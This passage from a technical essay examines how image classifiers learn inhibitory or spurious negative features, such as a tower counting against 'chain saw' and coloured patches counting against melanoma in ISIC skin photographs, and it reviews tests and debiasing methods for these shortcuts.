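Hamblin and colleagues instead look for *maximally tense images*, which strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. They multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the feature's gradient with respect to it, then add up the positive and negative products separately. An image is tense if both sums are large in magnitude. In such images, the negative weights prevent a mistake. Without these weights, for example, a duck's bill might excite a banana detector.

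They applied this to a neuron that detects curves with a particular orientation. Some of its tense images contained one curve that excited the neuron and another, elsewhere in the image, that inhibited it. In others, the same spot both excited and inhibited the neuron, which made those images harder to interpret.

A chain saw in front of a tower could be a tense image for the "chain saw" logit. In the worked example with the blade, machine and tower, the positive contributions add up to 3 and the tower contributes −0.8. One way to find the pictures that a test set lacks would be to rank a large collection of unlabelled photographs by the sums of their positive and negative contributions.

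The method relies on the two sums adding up to the feature's actual activation. For class logits, the match was close through most layers but poor when measured from the pixels. It was also worse in networks with batch normalization, a rescaling step that ResNets use throughout. In deep layers, many features shared the same tense images, which Hamblin and colleagues attribute to superposition.

### Comparing heat maps between classes

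Heat maps often highlight similar regions whichever class they are meant to explain. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) say a main cause is that standard methods explain one logit at a time, although the classifier's answer depends on how the logits compare. They compute maps for several classes and compare them at each pixel. This improved 18 attribution methods across seven network architectures, by up to a factor of two.

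The paper's first version, *Now you see me!* (2025), applies softmax across the classes at each pixel and keeps the pixel in a class's map only if that class's share is clearly above chance. One test combined four ImageNet pictures into a grid and measured what fraction of a class's attribution fell on the correct picture. In a ResNet-50, the method raised that fraction from 35% to 89% for Guided Backpropagation and from 72% to 91% for Grad-CAM.

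Testing for inhibition requires comparing classes, which this filter does, but it then removes the result. Suppose the tower's pixels have attributions of −0.1 for "chain saw", 0.3 for "church" and 0 for "golf ball". The first version divides these by 0.1 and applies softmax, giving shares of 1.7%, 93.6% and 4.7%. If the tower had no effect on "chain saw", that class's share would be 4.5%. Both 1.7% and 4.5% are far below the chance level of 33%, so the tower disappears from the "chain saw" map in either case. Comparing the original values for "chain saw" and "golf ball", −0.1 and 0, would preserve the difference.

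### Reading effects from the weights

For a feature just before the last layer, there is a simpler method that needs no pictures or edits. Raising feature l by one unit changes the logit of class i by

Eᵢₗ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Dⱼₗ

Here wᵢⱼ is the class's weight on activation j, and Dⱼₗ is the j-th entry of the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. Multiplying the class-weight matrix by the decoder matrix gives this number for every class-feature pair. For Flovik's ResNet-18, the result would have ten rows, one per class, and one column per SAE feature.

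The next step is to subtract each column's median, for the same reason as in the comparison with unrelated classes, and look for classes far below zero. A penalty specific to chain saws would appear as a clearly negative entry in the tower column.

The effect in a particular picture is the table entry multiplied by the feature's value there. In Flovik's SAE, that value can be negative, which reverses the effect. The table also leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which may affect the logits too.

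The table is more reliable than Flovik's edit in one respect, because it keeps the signs in the feature's direction. The edit ignores them, so it can lower a logit that the feature itself was lowering.

Inspecting the weights would have shown whether the tower feature directly lowers the "chain saw" logit relative to the other logits, so Flovik's claim that the link would be hard to find without an edit is too strong. The claim is fair for heat maps and top-activating pictures.

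Edits show whether any answers change. The table alone can't show this, because a change depends on how active the feature is in each picture and how large that picture's margin is. Researchers have to recompute the margins without the feature, which in the last layer is the same calculation as making the edit.

Edits are more valuable in earlier layers, where no single table gives a feature's effect on the logits. Gradients can estimate that effect, but they describe small changes, and removing a feature can be a large change. Flovik edited only the last layer and left earlier layers to future work.

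## When does a rise in accuracy reveal a spurious correlation?

Flovik inferred a spurious negative correlation from a slight rise in accuracy on chain saws. The rise supports that inference only if it would recur on new pictures and resulted from suppressing the tower feature. For the inference to be correct, the feature must also count against chain saws in particular, and the classifier must have learned this because towers were rare in its chain saw pictures.

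### Four pictures can be chance

Imagenette has 3,925 test pictures across ten classes, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, so a rise of one percentage point in accuracy on chain saws means about four more correct answers.

Flovik's test set may happen to contain more chain saw pictures that the edit helps than harms, so the result may not hold for other chain saw pictures. Rerunning the classifier on the same pictures wouldn't resolve this, because it would give the same answers. A sign test addresses the uncertainty by counting only the pictures whose answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the edit generally helps as often as it harms, each of these pictures is equally likely to be an improvement or a loss, so the probability of four improvements and no losses is 1/2⁴, or 1 in 16. Four losses and no improvements would be equally likely, so the two-sided p-value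 is 2/16 = 0.125. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which takes at least six improvements if there are no losses (p = 0.03).

A net rise in accuracy can also hide losses. If an edit corrects ten pictures and spoils six, accuracy rises by the same four pictures, but the sign test's p-value is 0.45. The test may be slightly too strict for an accurate classifier, though. Such a classifier has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so an edit that shifts margins at random should lower its accuracy.

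Nobody had predicted a change for chain saws in particular, so the test must also account for the other classes. Suppose four answers change in each of the eight classes other than church and petrol pump, and each change is equally likely to be an improvement or a loss. The chance that at least one class shows four improvements and no losses is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 40%. Dividing the 0.05 limit by eight to allow for this raises the requirement to nine improvements with no losses, which is an accuracy rise of about 2.3 percentage points. The requirement grows with each extra feature a researcher tries, and Flovik doesn't say how many features went through the same edit.

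### Why the opposite edit adds little

Enhancing the tower feature lowered accuracy on chain saws, but this mostly follows from the rise in accuracy under suppression, because the last layer is linear. While the straight-line formula holds, suppression changes a picture's margin over a given rival class by α(Rₖ − R_y), and enhancement changes it by −α(Rₖ − R_y). If suppression raises the margin by 0.3, enhancement must lower it by 0.3. This holds whether the 0.3 comes from a penalty on chain saws, a weaker rival or an unrelated feature that the edit also rescaled, so the enhancement result can't distinguish between these explanations.

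The new errors under enhancement provide some evidence against chance, because the two edits change the answers on different pictures. If each edit shifts the margin by 0.3, suppression corrects a picture whose margin is −0.2, while enhancement leaves it wrong. A picture with a margin of 0.2 stays correct under suppression but becomes an error under enhancement. The new errors therefore suggest that the shift extends beyond the pictures that suppression corrected. Reporting the change in margin for all the chain saw pictures would show this more directly than counting the few answers that changed.

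### Gains without a tower in the picture

A real and repeatable gain could still have nothing to do with towers, or it could come from weakening a rival class such as "petrol pump", which a comparison with unrelated classes would reveal.

Because Flovik's edit rescales whole activations, it also affects pictures without a tower. Suppose one activation in the tower feature has |cⱼ| = 0.5 and also responds to leaves. Its weight is −0.6 for the chain saw class and 0 for the rival class. In a picture of a chain saw among leaves, the activation is 2, so it lowers the chain saw logit by 1.2. At α = 1, the edit halves the weight, so the logit rises by 0.6. If that corrects the answer, accuracy on chain saws rises even though the picture contains no tower.

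Activation steering has a similar problem. Setting only the tower feature to zero avoids this problem, because that edit has no effect on pictures where the feature is inactive.

### Penalties with no basis in the data

Even if the tower feature itself lowers the chain saw score, the training data may not be the reason. When features share a limited number of activations, one feature can lower a class's score because it overlaps with another that does. Suppose each unit of the fish-scale feature lowers the chain saw logit by 2. If the tower direction overlaps with the fish-scale direction by 0.2 (the cosine of the angle between them), each unit of the tower feature lowers the logit by 0.4. This could happen even if towers were as common in chain saw images as in other images, although training would then tend to correct it.

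Hamblin and colleagues produced this kind of inhibition in small networks trained to output the absolute values of six independent inputs. An exact solution needs 12 hidden neurons, two per input. With 12, each input affected only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, though the networks still worked well. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that one sign of such interference is that a feature affects many others at once. To check for this, one can measure the tower feature's effect on all eight classes without towers. If those effects are widely scattered and "chain saw" just happens to be the lowest, interference explains the result as well as a learned penalty does.

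A connection can make a network's predictions worse without reflecting a spurious correlation in the training data. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calculates the direct connections between the inputs, features and outputs of a one-layer language model. The largest direct connection from the text fragment "IN" to an output raised the score of "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Removing such a connection improves the predictions, but the note describes such harmful weights as "not valid lessons that the model has learned". The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and their effects were about ten times as large as those of any harmful connection. If image classifiers are similar, interference is a more plausible explanation for a small effect than for a large one.

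The training loss could help distinguish a learned penalty from harmful interference. A learned penalty should still be useful on the training pictures, where it keeps the model from mistaking churches and petrol pumps for chain saws. Researchers could remove the tower feature's contribution, measured relative to the unrelated classes, from the chain saw logit alone and recompute the loss. If the loss rises, the penalty was useful overall, even if it hurt the few chain saws with towers. If the loss falls or stays the same, interference is more likely.

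The penalty could also be left over from the random weights that training started with. Flovik replaced the last layer of the pretrained ResNet-18 with a new one for Imagenette's ten classes. PyTorch, which Flovik used, by default draws the weights of such a layer at random from between about −0.044 and 0.044. For a feature direction of length 1, these starting weights typically raise or lower a class's logit by about 0.026 per unit of the feature. A feature value of 10 would typically shift the logit by about 0.26, which could change the predicted class of a borderline picture.

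Training was long enough to erase these weights. Flovik trained for ten passes through 9,469 images in batches of 16, or about 5,900 steps. Each step could typically change a weight by up to about 0.0001, so updates in a consistent direction would cancel a typical starting weight within a few hundred steps. A starting weight could plausibly survive only if its updates varied in direction and mostly cancelled each other out.

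Refitting the last layer would settle the question with little compute. If the earlier layers stay fixed and the loss includes a small penalty on large weights, the last layer has a single best set of weights, and training to convergence reaches it from any starting point. Any tower penalty that remains after refitting therefore can't be left over from that layer's earlier weights.

Interference is harder to rule out, but it should vary between networks. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained pairs of small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sampling of the data. The connections the task required were positive in both networks, but the interfering connections in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training,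 the interfering connections became more structured but still didn't fully agree between networks. Olah and colleagues call these findings very preliminary, and their networks are far simpler than an image classifier.

### Features that cancel noise

A feature can also get a negative weight because it makes another feature more accurate. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to suppressing a feature by editing a network. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it corrects for age, even though age alone doesn't predict the disease.

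Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe the simplest case:

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

Here z is the class, either 1 or −1, and η is noise. Suppose z is −1 and η is 1.5. The first input is then 0.5, which wrongly suggests class 1. Subtracting the second input, x₂ = 1.5, gives −1, the correct answer. The best weights are therefore 1 and −1, although x₂ is unrelated to the class.

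When the noise in the two inputs is only partly shared, the best weights satisfy w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the irrelevant input has a weight slightly larger in magnitude than the informative one.

Something similar could happen with towers. Suppose a machinery feature responds to chain saws but also, by mistake, to towers. The classifier can correct for this by subtracting the tower feature:

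| Picture | Machinery | Tower | Chain saw score | Score after removing the tower feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain saw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain saw and tower | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tower only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the tower feature raises the score of a chain saw in front of a tower from 1 to 2, so accuracy on chain saws could rise. But the tower itself didn't lower the score, which is also 1 for a chain saw with no tower behind it. The tower feature's negative weight only cancels the machinery feature's error, and it would be just as useful if towers were equally common in every class.

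Pasting a tower into a picture can therefore give a different result from removing the tower feature inside the network. In the example with x₁ and x₂, changing the noise changes both inputs but not the output. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about their version of the example. They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the subject could act as suppressors in image classification.

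Standard explanation methods don't distinguish suppressors from features related to the class. Haufe and colleagues list Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations, LIME and SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. Ablation doesn't distinguish them either, since Wilming and colleagues show that setting a suppressor's weight to zero increases the prediction error.

One method does give the suppressor zero importance in their example. Haufe and others proposed it in 2014, and it measures the covariance between each input and the model's output. For the tower, the test is whether pictures with a stronger tower feature have lower chain saw scores relative to unrelated classes. A covariance near zero would suggest that the tower feature is a suppressor. A negative covariance would not prove that the tower feature is responsible, because steeples and stained glass may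 lower the same scores.

A negative weight could have both origins, because a tower feature that corrects for a shared machinery cue may also appear less often in images of chain saws.

### Links that are missing from the labels

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, found that a trained network can connect two attributes that are barely correlated in its training labels. They studied 40 face classifiers, each of which recognises one attribute, such as "smiling" or "pointy nose". The classifiers came from a network trained on celebrity photographs and differed only in their last-layer weights. The method has three steps:

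1. An autoencoder, which compresses pictures and reconstructs them, encodes a photo.
2. A search changes the encoded version until the reconstructed photo gets a lower score from one classifier. The aim is a drop of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The other classifiers score the changed photo.

Cohen and colleagues then divided the change in another classifier's score by the change in the first classifier's score. A ratio of 1 means both scores fall by the same amount, 0 means the other score doesn't change, and −1 means it rises by as much as the first falls.

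They averaged this ratio over 400 photos per attribute and compared it with the correlations in the training labels. The ratio was high for "pointy nose" and "smiling", which were only weakly correlated in the labels, and low for "male" and "big nose", which were strongly correlated. So neither an effect inside a network nor a correlation in the data is enough to infer the other.

The first mismatch could also come from the autoencoder. When the search makes a nose less pointy, the autoencoder may also change the mouth, which would lower the "smiling" score even if the classifiers used separate features. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that biases in how the changed pictures are generated can affect the results. They also deliberately linked two classifiers by adding 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" score to the "smiling" score. In an example photo, the ratio rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This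 shows that the method can detect a real link, but not how often it reports a false one.

The links also vary between pictures. Only one of two example photos of pointy noses showed a link with "smiling". An average over all chain saw pictures could likewise hide a tower effect that occurs in only a few.

### Other autoencoders and other strengths

The result may also depend on which SAE supplied the tower feature. Li tested how well the effects of removing features carry over between SAEs in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers without assigning labels. For each of three combinations of network, layer and SAE size, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Li matched features across SAEs by the similarity of their directions, then removed each feature and its match separately. Li counted an effect as carrying over if the difference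 between the two changes in the network's output was at most half the size of the first change.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs whose effect carried over | Features whose effect carried over to all four other SAEs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 (57.5%) |

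When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the matches that passed didn't do so by chance. But two features with similar directions could still fail, because they can be active on different parts of an image. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 closest matches failed.

Flovik's check with ten SAEs covered only dominant features, which are probably among the easiest to reproduce. Testing the tower feature would take little compute because it lies just before the last layer. If features from two SAEs add the same numbers to a picture's activations, removing either one must have the same effect on every logit. If the effect didn't reproduce, the evidence for a tower penalty would depend on how one SAE divided up the activations. The classifier could still have the penalty, since its weights are the same whichever SAE is used.

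Comparisons between features also depend on the strength of the edits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, studied this in language models that chose between "is" and "are". They edited the same group of SAE features with two methods of calculating the features' values. To compare the edits fairly, they rescaled the second edit to match the first in either the total change to the activations or the change in output probabilities.

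In one set of 304 inputs, the first edit made the model prefer the intended verb in 175. When Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the activation changes, the second edit failed in 11 of those 175 and succeeded in one other. When they matched the change in the output instead, both edits gave the same result on all 304. Neither rule is always best, since in 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the size of the change separately at each word position gave the closest agreement.

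The 11 failures occurred although the average difference between the edits' effects was only 0.18 logits. Such differences matter in borderline cases, which probably make up a slight rise in chain saw accuracy. Using the same α for two of Flovik's features doesn't make the edits equally strong, because the features can involve different activations to different degrees.

### A sequence of tests

The following tests start with the cheapest. Together they would show whether the chain saw result comes from a spurious negative correlation:

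1. **Count the towers.** People should mark towers in the training pictures without using the tower feature, since its name may be wrong. Imagenette has about 950 training pictures per class. If none of the chain saw pictures contains a tower, the true share is probably below 0.3%. If towers are as common with chain saws as in the rest of the dataset, there is no negative correlation to learn, and a suppressor or interference becomes more likely.

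2. **Find the pictures that improved.** Under Flovik's edit, the gains should fall mainly on chain saw pictures in which the tower feature is active. Researchers should then remove only that feature and check whether any gain remains. They also need to check the sign of the feature's value, since a negative one reverses the effect. Finally, they should look at the corrected pictures to see whether they contain towers.

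3. **Paste towers into chain saw pictures.** The saw should stay fully visible, and control pictures should have other objects of the same size in the same place. A learned penalty predicts that towers lower the chain saw logit, relative to unrelated classes, more than the control objects do. A pure suppressor predicts no such difference. The tower feature must respond to the pasted towers for the test to count, since they may look unnatural.

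4. **Compare with random features.** Researchers can repeat the edit with other SAE features and with random directions, matching the strength both by the change in activations and by the change in output probabilities. If many of them help chain saws as much as the tower feature does, the result isn't specific to towers. If none of 200 random directions does, the p-value for that comparison is about 0.005.

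5. **Repeat over random seeds.** This means training new SAEs, new last layers and whole new networks. Fine-tuning the same pretrained ResNet-18 several times isn't enough, because every copy starts with the same overlaps between features. An interference effect could then recur each time.

6. **Retrain with counterexamples.** One version of the training set should gain chain saw pictures with towers, and a control version should gain the same number with other objects. If the penalty shrinks only in the first version, the classifier's treatment of towers depends on how often they appear with chain saws. But these counterexamples would also train away an accidental penalty. A further version should therefore leave the chain saw pictures alone and remove the pictures with towers from every other class. A penalty learned from those pictures should then not form, while one caused by interference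 or the starting weights could remain.

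## What harm can a spurious negative correlation do, and can it be removed?

Missing a few chain saws hurts nobody, but a skin cancer classifier with the same kind of flaw could classify a melanoma as benign because of something next to it in the photograph. Researchers have trained classifiers that make this mistake.

### A coloured patch that counts against cancer

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions, which researchers use to train classifiers to tell cancerous lesions from benign ones. Many of the photographs of benign lesions show a large coloured patch on the skin. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found that a network trained on the ISIC photographs learned to treat the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Their attempt to fix this made the patches a common test case.

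Some papers describe the patches as plasters and others as colour calibration charts. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, trace the patches to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed them next to healthy moles. Melanoma is rare in children, which would explain why the patches never appear beside a cancer.

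Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign pictures and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. About 11.5% of all the pictures are malignant, compared with 19.5% of those without a patch and none of those with one. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy on this dataset both by treating a patch as evidence against cancer and by treating a missing patch as evidence for it.

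The evidence here is much better than for the tower. The counts show the negative correlation, and a patch on the skin has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous. Nauta and colleagues tested the causal claim by cutting patches out of benign pictures and pasting them into malignant ones. They discarded pictures in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 pictures.

Adding a patch to the picture cut the share of these cancers that their classifier recognised from 88.6% to 19.1%.

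Covering some skin could also have lowered the scores, so Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with artificial skin instead. The large drops disappeared, which means the patches themselves caused them.

With only two classes, the experiment can't tell a penalty on "malignant" from support for "benign", but the patient's cancer goes unnoticed either way.

Penzel and Denzler repeated the test on four kinds of network. They trained each one twice, once on data in which half of the benign moles had patches and once on data without patches. Then they gradually blended patches into ten melanoma pictures that the networks had classified correctly, using five patches per picture. In ResNet-18, the output changed by an average of 0.0053 per step after training with patches and by 0.0006 after training without them.

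On average, the three convolutional networks trained with patches changed their prediction from melanoma to healthy. The vision transformer's output changed less, and its prediction stayed correct. Ten pictures are too few to conclude that transformers are safer, but the difference between the two training sets appeared in all four networks.

### Why ordinary testing hides the harm

The ISIC training and test pictures contain no cancers with patches. The classifier that missed four out of five such cancers recognised 90.2% of cancers in the ordinary test set.

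The ordinary test set does contain the opposite error, in which a benign lesion looks suspicious because it has no patch. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy separately for each group of ISIC pictures. Its standard network was right on 96.5% of benign lesions with a patch but only 55.9% of those without one, so someone with a harmless mole and no patch would often get a false alarm.

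The patch probably doesn't account for that whole gap. When Nauta and colleagues replaced the patches in benign pictures with artificial skin, their own classifier's accuracy on those pictures fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. Its accuracy on benign pictures that never had a patch was 53.7%, so the pictures with patches seem to be easier to classify for other reasons too.

The number of extra cancers a clinic would miss depends on how often patches appear beside cancers in its photographs. Suppose 1,000 patients have melanoma and 2% of their photographs include a patch. The classifier would miss about 14 extra cancers, given the drop that Nauta and colleagues measured. If half of the photographs included a patch, it would miss about 350. These experiments used research classifiers, so they show what the flaw can do, but not how many patients it has affected.

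### Training a classifier to ignore the patch

The simplest remedy is to leave the pictures with patches out of the training data. Rieger and colleagues tried this and also developed a method that keeps those pictures. The method finds the patch in each picture by its unusual colour, estimates how much that region contributes to the output, and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the contribution isn't zero.

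The F1 score combines the share of cancers found with the share of alarms that are correct. On test pictures without patches, F1 was 0.56 after standard training, 0.59 after leaving out the pictures with patches and 0.61 with the penalty. The gains are modest, but this test couldn't show the main benefit, because it had no cancers with patches.

Hesse and colleagues built a test that could. They took a balanced set of 1,168 ISIC training pictures and 524 test pictures, then added a synthetic coloured patch to every benign training picture and to no malignant one. They fine-tuned a version of ResNet-50 on this data with three different losses:

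- **No debiasing:** L = C
- **Presence debiasing:** L = C + 2λa_benign
- **Presence and absence debiasing:** L = C + λ(a_benign + a_malignant)

C is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The terms a_benign and a_malignant measure how strongly the patch affects each class's score, in either direction. The factor of 2 gives both kinds of debiasing the same total weight.

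Presence debiasing, the established approach, computes attributions only for the correct class. Every training picture with a patch is benign, so the method does not penalise the patch's effect on the "malignant" score. If the patch adds 2 to the "benign" score and subtracts 2 from the "malignant" score, removing the first effect still leaves the "malignant" score 2 points lower than it would be without the patch. The third loss also penalises the effect on the "malignant" score, using the non-target attributions that Hesse and colleagues proposed for finding inhibition.

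They tested each network on pictures without patches and on malignant pictures with a patch added. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Average, no patch | Malignant, patch added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patches on benign pictures, no debiasing | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
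| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| No patches in training | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 | not reported |

Without debiasing, the network had learned little except to look for the patch. It classified almost every picture without a patch as malignant, and every malignant picture with a patch as benign. Presence debiasing made it useful on pictures without patches, but it still missed 83% of the cancers in pictures with a patch. Also penalising the patch's effect on "malignant" raised accuracy on those cancers from 17% to 43%. This is strong evidence that much of the remaining harm came from the patch counting against "malignant".

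Hesse and colleagues conclude that the network is "largely debiased", because its average accuracy on images without patches matches that of a network trained without any patches. But adding a patch still cut its accuracy on cancers from 0.88 to 0.43, which is below the 0.5 that guessing would achieve.

The networks also make different errors, even though their averages match. The debiased network misclassified 26% of benign lesions without a patch as malignant, compared with 16% for the network trained only on images without patches. The debiased network may still be using the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer.

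Hesse and colleagues also chose λ by how well the network performed on unbiased data. A developer who has only biased data can't do that and might choose a worse value.

They repeated the experiment with a weaker bias, which affected only half the training pictures, and with a vision transformer. This table shows average accuracy over both classes. In the columns marked "reversed", the malignant test pictures had patches and the benign ones didn't.

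| Training | Weaker bias, reversed | Weaker bias, no patches | Transformer, reversed | Transformer, no patches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No debiasing | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

With the weaker bias, all three networks perform equally well on pictures without patches. Only the reversed test shows that two of them fail badly when a patch appears beside a cancer. Real datasets probably resemble this case more than the one in which every benign picture has a patch. In the transformer, the extra penalty added only 4 percentage points on the reversed test, so its benefit varies a lot between networks.

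### Why some of the harm remains

The penalty applies only to training pictures, and none of them shows a patch beside a cancer. A network can avoid the penalty on every benign picture and still respond to a patch beside a lesion that looks different. Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple statistical model. In that model, removing a feature's influence at the training points removes it elsewhere only if the whole model is very smooth, and forcing it to be that smooth can reduce its accuracy.

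One proposed remedy is to change the patch's pixels during training in whatever way most increases the loss, while still requiring the model to give the right answer. Combined with a penalty on the patch's influence, this raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%. Accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 70.4%, and it also fell with every other remedy compared.

The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the network got worse at recognising cancer. None of the cancers in the test set had a patch, so the standard network could classify many of them correctly just from the absence of a patch. Removing the shortcut also removes those correct answers. Still, a clinic that used the new network would miss more cancers of the kind in this test set unless it lowered the threshold for an alarm.

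Some of the harm may not come from the correlation. Nauta and colleagues replaced every patch in the training data with artificial skin and retrained their classifier, so it could no longer learn to associate patches with benign lesions. Pasting patches into malignant pictures still lowered the share of cancers it recognised from 83.9% to 51.2%. The researchers suggest that the classifier behaves unreliably on patches because it never saw any in training.

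The networks that Penzel and Denzler trained without patches barely reacted to them, so a strong reaction to an unfamiliar patch isn't inevitable. The difference may arise because Nauta and colleagues retrained only the last layers of their network. The earlier layers still came from ImageNet, where blocks of colour help in recognising objects. Consistent with this, Penzel and Denzler found that networks with their original ImageNet weights reacted more to patches than networks fine-tuned on skin pictures without patches.

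To judge the debiasing, we need a score missing from the first table, which is how the network trained without patches did on cancers with a patch. If it also scored about 0.43, the remaining error would come from unfamiliarity and the debiasing would have worked. If it scored 0.77, as it did on cancers without a patch, most of the bias would remain.

Training on photographs of cancers with patches would deal with both problems, since the network would learn that a patch doesn't rule out cancer. Giving more weight to the existing groups of pictures can't substitute for this, because none of them shows a cancer with a patch. Heo and colleagues tried a method that focuses training on whichever group has the highest loss, and accuracy on the worst group rose only from 55.9% to 58.5%.

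### Is suppressing the feature a repair?

Suppressing a feature in a finished network is an alternative that needs no retraining. In the tower experiment, it slightly raised accuracy on chain saws but lowered it on petrol pumps, because the edit weakened a feature that was harmful for classifying chain saws and useful for classifying petrol pumps.

Changing only the chain saw class's weights would be more precise. In the earlier worked example, the tower had a weight of −1 for "chain saw" and 2 for "petrol pump". Take the same picture of a chain saw in front of a tower, and add a picture of a petrol pump with the same machine and tower activations but no blade. The two edits change the margins as follows:

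| Edit | Margin, chain saw picture | Margin, petrol pump picture |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −0.9 | 2.9 |
| Set the tower feature to zero | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Set only the chain saw class's tower weight to zero | −0.1 | 2.1 |

Removing the feature corrects the chain saw picture but removes most of the petrol pump's margin. The narrower edit reduces that margin much less, but the chain saw is still misclassified because the tower still raises the score for "petrol pump". Raising the chain saw's tower weight above zero would correct the answer, but towers would then count in favour of chain saws, which is just as spurious. Flovik didn't try this edit.

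A different way to limit the damage is to suppress the feature only in some pictures. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, tested this on ISIC pictures with three kinds of artifact, meaning something in the photograph that isn't part of the lesion: plasters, skin markings and reflections. For each artifact, they found a direction v in the network's activations and applied the correction

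a′ = a − v(v · (a − z))

Here a is the picture's activations, and z is the average activations over pictures without the artifact. If v has length 1, this sets the strength of the artifact direction to its average in pictures without the artifact and leaves everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged.

The correction would do no harm if ordinary pictures didn't vary along v, but they do. The direction for reflections, for example, was also active on pale skin and white spots, which may matter for the diagnosis. Bareeva and colleagues therefore applied the correction only when a detector found the artifact, only when the network predicted a class associated with it, or only when both were true. These are the accuracies on pictures without artifacts, in percent:

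| Network | No correction | Correct every picture | Correct only if both conditions hold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

Correcting every picture was clearly worse than doing nothing. The conditional version avoided nearly all of that damage, partly because it left most of these pictures uncorrected. It was less successful at removing the artifact's influence. In ResNet-18, it lowered the artifact's share of attribution only from 9.1% to 8.6%, and even correcting every picture lowered it only to 8.2%.

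Bareeva and colleagues also added a reflection to every test picture. VGG16's accuracy was then 20.1% without correction, 56.8% when every picture was corrected and 27.4% when only pictures that met both conditions were corrected. The conditional version did worse because pictures that needed correction often didn't meet the conditions.

The condition for applying a correction is especially important when a feature counts against a class. A correction applied only when the network predicts "melanoma" would miss pictures in which a plaster has prevented that prediction. Bareeva and colleagues applied the correction for plasters when the network predicted an ordinary mole, the class to which it wrongly assigns those pictures.

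### Removing single features with sparse autoencoders

SAEs might reduce the side effects by separating the unwanted feature from useful ones. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues tried this on CLIP, which labels a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They looked for SAE features that were more active when an irrelevant attribute was present, then set them to zero.

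One test was to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female regardless of hair colour. Blond hair is less common among the men, so it can count against "male". Suppressing the "blond" features raised accuracy on the worst combination of gender and hair colour from 77.8% to 81.1%, and overall accuracy rose slightly too. Choosing some of the network's own neurons in the same way and setting them to zero had almost no effect.

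A second test used pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Suppressing the background features raised accuracy on the worst group only from 22.4% to 24.6%, and in several layers it changed nothing. Backgrounds may be harder to separate from the rest of a picture than hair colour. These are the best results from twelve layers and several SAEs, so the gain of about 2 points could partly be luck.

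Joseph and colleagues got larger gains when they allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%. Accuracy on the worst group then reached 86.7% for the celebrity images and 36.6% for the bird images. The trade-off is similar to the one between chain saws and petrol pumps, but here the researchers limited the losses in advance.

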